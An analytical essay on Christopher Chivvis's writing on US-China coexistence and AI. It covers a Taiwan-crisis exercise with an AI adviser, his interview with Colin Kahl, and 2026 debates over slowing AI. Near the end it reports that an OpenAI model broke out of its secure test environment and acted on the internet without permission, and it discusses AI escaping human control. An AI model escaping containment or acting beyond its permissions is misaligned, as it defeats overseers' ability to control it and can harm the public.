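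Military parity in East Asia is harder to achieve. Chivvis rejects a grand bargain in which Washington would let Beijing have Taiwan, partly because it might embolden China elsewhere. He would instead deter China with more American submarines, bombers and long-range missiles, better-protected bases, stronger allies and a better defence plan for Taiwan. To reassure Beijing, American officials would avoid any hint that they supported Taiwanese independence, and might return to criticising Taiwan publicly if it moved towards it.

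Chivvis finds a "silver lining" in China's plan to have 1,500 nuclear warheads by 2035. If Chinese leaders were sure that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike, they might be more willing to discuss limits. He is less worried about Chinese power further afield. China's navy may grow from 370 to 435 ships while America's stays at about 290, but the American fleet is heavier and more capable, and China has only one military base outside Asia, in Djibouti.

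Chivvis recommends adopting some of China's proposals for reforming the world order and giving countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia more say in global institutions. He also thinks that emphasizing democracy does not always help Washington win support for other rules, such as the ban on aggression. This is a change of emphasis from *Toppling Qaddafi*, which defended a war fought partly for liberal principles.

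### Technology in the scenario

Chivvis expected technology to remain a source of friction for years, because AI, biotechnology and quantum computing affect both economic and military power. The Biden administration had restricted exports of advanced semiconductors, and pressure to restrict more was growing. As the restrictions expanded, China's complaint that America wanted to hold back the whole Chinese economy would become more credible, and retaliation more likely.

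But he thought the dispute could subside by the 2030s. Export controls can delay China's progress but cannot stop it, because China has a strong research base. As that base grows, each new restriction adds less to American security. Later controls would also apply to less important technologies, since Washington would have restricted the most important ones first. Existing restrictions would probably stay, but new ones would come more slowly, and Beijing would get used to them. Chivvis pointed out that the United States often withholds its most advanced technology even from close allies.

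The argument depends on Washington stopping when further controls no longer make sense, but it could just as easily respond to Chinese progress by tightening them. The argument is also weaker for a technology that keeps producing new military uses, because the list of important items would never be finished. At this stage Chivvis treated AI mainly as one advanced technology among several, and as an area where the two governments might agree on some norms.

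### Doubts among the contributors

Evan Medeiros, who was President Obama's chief adviser on Asia, set out five possible futures in the next chapter. The best is a "condominium", in which the two countries run world affairs together, followed by détente, muddling through, a slow slide into rivalry, and a new cold war that occasionally turns hot. Chivvis's scenario is closest to détente, which Medeiros thought would require both governments to recognise the danger, accept restraint and win support for it at home. He thought they would do so only after a jolt, such as a frightening crisis or a change of leaders. Muddling through needs little more than distrust, inertia and luck. Medeiros also expected technology controls to keep expanding in that future, as each side reacted to the other.

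Stephen Walt, a Harvard scholar of international relations, used the main theories in the field to assess the prospects for peace between the United States and China. Realists think that states must look after their own security because no world government will do it for them. Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, conclude that a great power should gain as much power as it can. On this view, China will try to dominate Asia, and the United States must do whatever it takes to prevent that, including slowing China's economy. Chivvis's bargain would then be unstable from the start. Defensive realists reply that a state that grabs too much power frightens others into uniting against it, so both countries would be safer with limited aims. Walt thought peace had the best chance if leaders combined this view with extensive trade, but he did not predict that they would.

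Walt also described a theory that rapid shifts in power make war more likely because both sides may think they can win. This complicates Chivvis's faith in parity, since a shifting balance can be more dangerous than a lopsided one. Taylor Fravel and Eric Heginbotham, who study Asian security at MIT, offer some reassurance. They cite a projection that Chinese growth will average 3.7% a year, down from 6.6% since 2010. The gap between the two economies would still narrow, but more slowly, with America's going from 24% larger than China's in 2024 to 2% larger in 2034.

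Fravel and Heginbotham, however, disagreed with Chivvis on arms control. They thought it unlikely within the decade and looked for steps that the United States could take alone, such as hardening its airbases and buying fewer weapons meant for targets deep inside China. These steps would reduce the temptation for either side to strike first in a crisis. George Perkovich, a nuclear specialist at Carnegie, thought talks were possible but wanted Washington to offer much more. It would have to promise not to attack China's nuclear forces pre-emptively and agree to limit its missile defences. China would also have reason to doubt any American promise, given how often the Senate has refused to ratify treaties and presidents have abandoned agreements.

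John Culver, a former CIA analyst of East Asia, thought Beijing would find it hard to see an American gesture of reassurance as anything but self-serving or weak. He thought a major crisis was increasingly "a matter of when, rather than if". There were obstacles in Washington too. Wertheim wrote that Americans would probably have to fear war with China more than they feared losing their lead. The economist Fred Bergsten warned that a second Trump presidency could poison the domestic politics of China policy and disable American alliances. Trump won the election the following month.

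### The case for a harder line

Others rejected the goal itself. Six months before Carnegie's volume came out, Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, accused the Biden administration of putting a short-term thaw ahead of long-term victory in *No Substitute for Victory* (2024). In The Washington Post in May 2024, they called "managing competition" a rehash of the détente that had failed in the 1970s and said it bred complacency.

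Chivvis answered this kind of criticism in his chapter without naming the critics. He conceded that relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but called it "superficial" to dismiss détente for that reason. In his view, détente reduced the risk of war throughout the 1970s and helped later efforts to end the Cold War. The first claim is more persuasive than the second, because a decade of renewed hostility and a large American arms build-up make it hard to say what détente contributed to the end of the Cold War.

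Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank on whose board Walt sits, published a more direct reply to Gallagher and Pottinger. It objected that they had not adequately described what victory would look like, and that China would have little reason to back down if it thought America wanted to defeat it regardless of how it behaved. This is a serious gap in their case. Chivvis's case also has a gap, because his bargain works only if China's leaders can be content with less than dominance. His evidence on growth, ships and bases shows that China would struggle to take over America's global role. It is much less useful for judging whether China would attack Taiwan, which is close to its coast and within reach of most of its forces.

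## How Chivvis came to write on AI, and what they have argued

In June 2024, four months before the coexistence volume came out, Chivvis published what appears to be his first article on artificial intelligence, *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024). In it, he and Jennifer Kavanagh imagined an AI system advising the president's National Security Council while China blockaded Taiwan. Kavanagh was then a senior fellow in the American Statecraft Program and also worked with Chivvis on its study of how US strategy changes.

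Chivvis did not explain in the article why he had taken up AI. He came closest in November 2025, when he introduced a podcast episode, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), by saying that historians of the 2020s would pick out two trends, a more multipolar world with China at its centre and the emergence of AI. But he was explaining why the subject was worth discussing, more than a year after he had started writing about it, so his route to it has to be inferred from his earlier work. He had run war games on how a conflict with Russia might turn nuclear, and by 2024 he was working on how to avoid a war over Taiwan. A scenario in which an AI gives advice during a Taiwan crisis combined the two. The subject was also topical, since American and Chinese officials had held preliminary talks on AI safety in May 2024.

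### An AI adviser in a Taiwan crisis

Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote the blockade scenario and asked technology and regional experts to work through it. They wanted to see how AI might affect the speed of decisions, groupthink, the balance between government agencies and each side's reading of the other.

The exercise suggested that AI could slow decisions down, although defence officials usually expect it to speed them up. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, had said in November 2023 that it could help commanders decide faster and better. When the organisers offered a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military options and explain their likely consequences, the experts immediately asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human specialists in the room. The group now had more material to check and had to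 decide whether to trust the assistant, as they would with a new adviser.

False information could use up more time. The group considered a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. Even if officials suspected the video was fake, members of Congress and the public might demand a tougher response before anyone could prove it was, and might keep demanding one afterwards. In 2017, Chivvis advised Congress to discredit Russian outlets instead of rebutting each false story, but there may be no time to do either in the first hours of a crisis.

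Later research supports only part of the claim about speed. Virginia Commonwealth University describes two large simulations in which Christopher Whyte compared how military and policy professionals behaved with no AI, AI as a support tool, and AI that could make decisions itself. Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much more as people do in an ordinary crisis when it was only a tactical aid. The assistant in the Taiwan exercise was also an aid, so some of the delay there may have come from its novelty. Chivvis and Kavanagh allow for this, since they thought training and earlier experience with a system could determine whether it helped or harmed.

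### Groupthink and the agency that owns the machine

If the United States decides more slowly, it might lose the initiative but make a better decision. An AI assistant could argue against the option everyone prefers, or point out one that nobody has considered. It could also counter anchoring bias, the habit of fixating on the first option raised, and recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information.

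The same assistant could make groupthink worse if people trusted it too much. One of the experts compared it to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior intelligence analyst might hesitate to contradict it, especially when time was short, and the group could accept its answer without testing it. The president would still sign the order, but might have no real alternative to consider. Chivvis and Kavanagh therefore doubted that keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve what the system does, would be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

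They also expected AI to shift power between agencies. A system reflects the assumptions of the people who build it, so one built by the Defense Department might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere. The richest agencies can afford the best systems, which favours the Pentagon over the State Department. Chivvis had worried about the same imbalance in 2017, when he told Congress not to pay for new military spending by cutting civilian programmes. But commercial firms lead AI development, according to the article, so every agency might buy its models from the same few companies, which would weaken the argument. Even then, an agency that chose the data and wrote the instructions would have some influence over the advice.

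### Mistaking a malfunction for a plan

The most worrying part of the article is about misperception. Chivvis and Kavanagh start from the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that people tend to see others' actions as more coordinated and deliberate than they are. They then asked the experts to suppose that China had embedded an AI system deep in its decision-making and taken humans out of the loop. Beijing might do this openly to make a threat credible, because Chinese leaders could not back down if a machine would escalate automatically once the Americans crossed some line.

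But the experts then found China's intentions very hard to interpret, because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had made a given move. An aggressive step might be part of the system's design or the result of a software fault. If American officials assumed it was deliberate, they might retaliate for something nobody in Beijing had ordered. They would also find it harder to send signals to China, since a gesture meant to calm a human leader may have no effect on an algorithm.

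As evidence, they cited *Algorithms and Influence: Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, a study by the political scientists Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022). It reported two survey experiments on US national security experts, each of which varied one detail of a story and compared the answers. One varied whether AI or people had analysed the intelligence. The other varied whether an accident that killed American troops involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon or only human operators. Respondents thought the accident deserved retaliation more when it involved the AI-enabled weapon.

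Chivvis and Kavanagh wrote that the experiment had "found just this", which overstates how closely it matches their argument. The experiment suggests that experts are less forgiving of a machine's mistake than of a person's, which is different from believing the mistake was deliberate. Both reactions could lead to escalation, but they need different remedies. Proof of a malfunction would correct a misreading, but it might do little for people who already knew the weapon had malfunctioned and were angry anyway.

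Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg also found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. The Carnegie article leaves out this result, which points towards restraint. In 2026 Horowitz returned to the question in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, noting that leaders who know AI is risky might use it more cautiously, and that the evidence either way was still "nascent" at best.

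### How much weight the exercise can bear

Chivvis and Kavanagh do not say how many experts took part or who they were, and they report no votes or measurements. They call the work an "initial survey" of the problem. Some of its main points, including the analyst who is afraid to contradict the machine and the Pentagon's advantage over other agencies, seem to be their own reasoning rather than accounts of what the experts said or did.

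*Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports a wargame with a more formal design than the Carnegie exercise. In it, 107 national security experts handled a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the second round the president used an AI-enabled weapon whatever the team had advised, and a misfire caused casualties among China's maritime militia. The researchers randomly varied what they told each team about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, so they could see whether those details changed the players' choices. The Carnegie exercise had no comparison group, so nobody can say whether its experts would have questioned an unfamiliar human adviser just as closely.

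The exercise is still useful as a list of things that could go wrong. It led Chivvis and Kavanagh to recommend that officials train with AI tools before a crisis and learn about the adversary's systems as well as their own. They also recommended that Washington pursue something "akin to an arms control regime", meaning shared norms about acceptable uses of AI that would have to include China. They admitted that agreeing on principles and checking compliance would be difficult, especially because private companies lead the field and the technology changes fast. Chivvis presented the exercise again that July in a video, *Is AI the Future of National Security?* (2024).

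### The conversation with Colin Kahl

In November 2025, Chivvis interviewed Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden and directs an international studies institute at Stanford. The subject had widened from a single crisis to the whole AI competition with China. As host, Chivvis made many of his points as questions, so not all of them are settled positions. But throughout, he pressed Kahl on what the United States would actually lose if it fell behind.

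Chivvis divided the competition into three parts: inventing the best technology, using it throughout the economy, and AI diffusion, the spread of one country's models, chips and data centres to others. Kahl added the adoption of AI by national security agencies and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. Chivvis asked why it mattered to Americans whether Nigeria, say, built its systems on American or Chinese AI. Kahl said that Chinese models censor topics such as Tiananmen Square and that Chinese systems can help governments watch their citizens. When Chivvis asked whether American AI would also strengthen an authoritarian government that bought it, Kahl conceded that it could.

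They disagreed more sharply about weapons. Chivvis thought most people would want a human to make the decision to kill, and asked why the most powerful country in the world could not insist on that. Kahl agreed that people should decide on the use of force and answer for it, but said they could not always steer a weapon to its target, because an enemy can jam the link. He gave the example of an American missile that can loiter until an enemy radar switches on and then attack it without further orders. Kahl's test was whether commanders had good reason to trust the weapon. That is reasonable for the side that fires it, but it does not help the other side tell a malfunction from an attack, which was the danger in the Taiwan exercise.

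Chivvis warned mainly about threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that the United States would lose to China unless it lifted its AI regulations. Chivvis called this a "fairly self-interested point of view" and feared that exaggerating the competition would push the United States into steps it would regret.

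Kahl's figures on chips supported him. China's Huawei would make several hundred thousand of its best AI chips in 2025, each 60 to 70% as good as a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia would ship 7 million, including millions of a much better model. Kahl put about 75% of the world's high-end AI computing power in the United States or under American companies, against 15% for China. He thought this gave the United States time. But he put the American lead in AI models at only about six months, and China was far ahead in industrial robots, having installed some 300,000 in 2024 to America's 35,000.

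Chivvis used this lead to argue for caution. He said that falling behind China in some areas would be bad, but that most of the losses they had discussed were not catastrophic, while terrorists with AI tools, or a system that pursued its own goals, might cause a catastrophe. He asked whether that was not "an argument for trying to take it slowly", or at least for using some of the lead to seek common ground with Beijing. He included superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds the most capable humans in nearly every field, among the dangers, but called it "very far in the future".

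Kahl doubted that either country would slow down, because governments and companies both had too much at stake. He described the race as "baked in". When Chivvis replied that mutual restraint is effectively what arms control is about, Kahl said that inspectors can count bombers on a runway but cannot easily observe a technology that is "laced into everything". Chivvis agreed that this was a real problem. Kahl also argued that slowing down carried catastrophic risks of its own, since a war over Taiwan would be a catastrophe and he thought AI-guided drones might help deter it.

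Kahl was open to talks and thought the United States and China could cooperate against a few shared dangers, as Washington and Moscow had on smallpox and nuclear proliferation during the Cold War. China's rulers did not want terrorists to build pathogens or AI to escape human control. Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide on the launch of nuclear weapons, though reaching that agreement had taken years. The cooperation Kahl had in mind is close to what Chivvis and Kavanagh had proposed, and much less than an agreement to slow AI development as a whole.

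### Arms control and the events of 2026

The conversation seems to be Chivvis's latest substantial public statement on AI, so his stated views predate a year in which much of the debate changed.

The bluntest case against them came in July 2026 from the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued that American courts would hold American companies to any agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They pointed to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear agreements. They also argued that China had a motive to propose limits, because it was behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They thought verification was almost impossible, because the same model can draft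 a legal brief or an online fraud without any change that an inspector could see. They wanted the United States instead to go as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and talent.

The point about verification is strong against a treaty that tries to regulate every use of AI, but weaker against limits on the largest training projects, which need huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Dodge and Hochberg rely on that concentration when they call for export controls, yet they say that computing power cannot be inspected or capped. They also admit that some chips get past the existing controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments can learn to police chips well enough to deny them to China, they could use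 some of the same methods to check an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section with the verification argument.

Later events fit Chivvis's view of the AI industry less well. In 2025 he had described business leaders who wanted fewer rules in order to beat China. Kahl had also told him that corporate competition made a slowdown very unlikely. But in June and July 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies all said that safety might require slower development. On 12 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay that set out a plan for slowing down.

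Their reasons also make "very far in the future" look complacent. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott 2026) recounts that in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its secure test environment and acted on the internet without permission. This was an early form of the loss of control that Kahl thought could become a serious concern within five years, though it does not amount to superintelligence. Chivvis's argument for caution does not depend on his timetable, and it becomes stronger if superintelligence is closer than he thought.

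He would also find more support among his peers than he might have expected. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the survey had 111 respondents and was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The survey is better evidence that such doubts are respectable in Washington than it is of how common they are.

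The governments did not follow. Kahl had put the chance of a slowdown under President Trump at zero, and on 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. His team had announced an AI dialogue and a hotline before Xi's state visit to Washington that week, but the meeting produced no further details. Prescott, who wrote about the summit for Chivvis's programme, thought the hotline might just be an arrangement for the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier to phone each other. Even a modest channel could help with the problem in the Taiwan exercise, because Beijing could use it to say that a machine had malfunctioned, though Washington would still have to believe it.

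Trump said after the summit that China also wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", but Chinese opinion was more divided. The foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War script". But in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Matt Sheehan (2026) found that many Chinese technology and policy specialists were sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it, and that some influential ones were interested. The official attacks were mostly about how Amodei had treated China. He wanted tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, because he thought that lead determined how much American companies could slow down. Such controls may help keep the lead, but they make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach. According to Kahl, Chinese officials had already asked the Biden administration to lift export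 controls as a condition for discussing AI and strategic stability.
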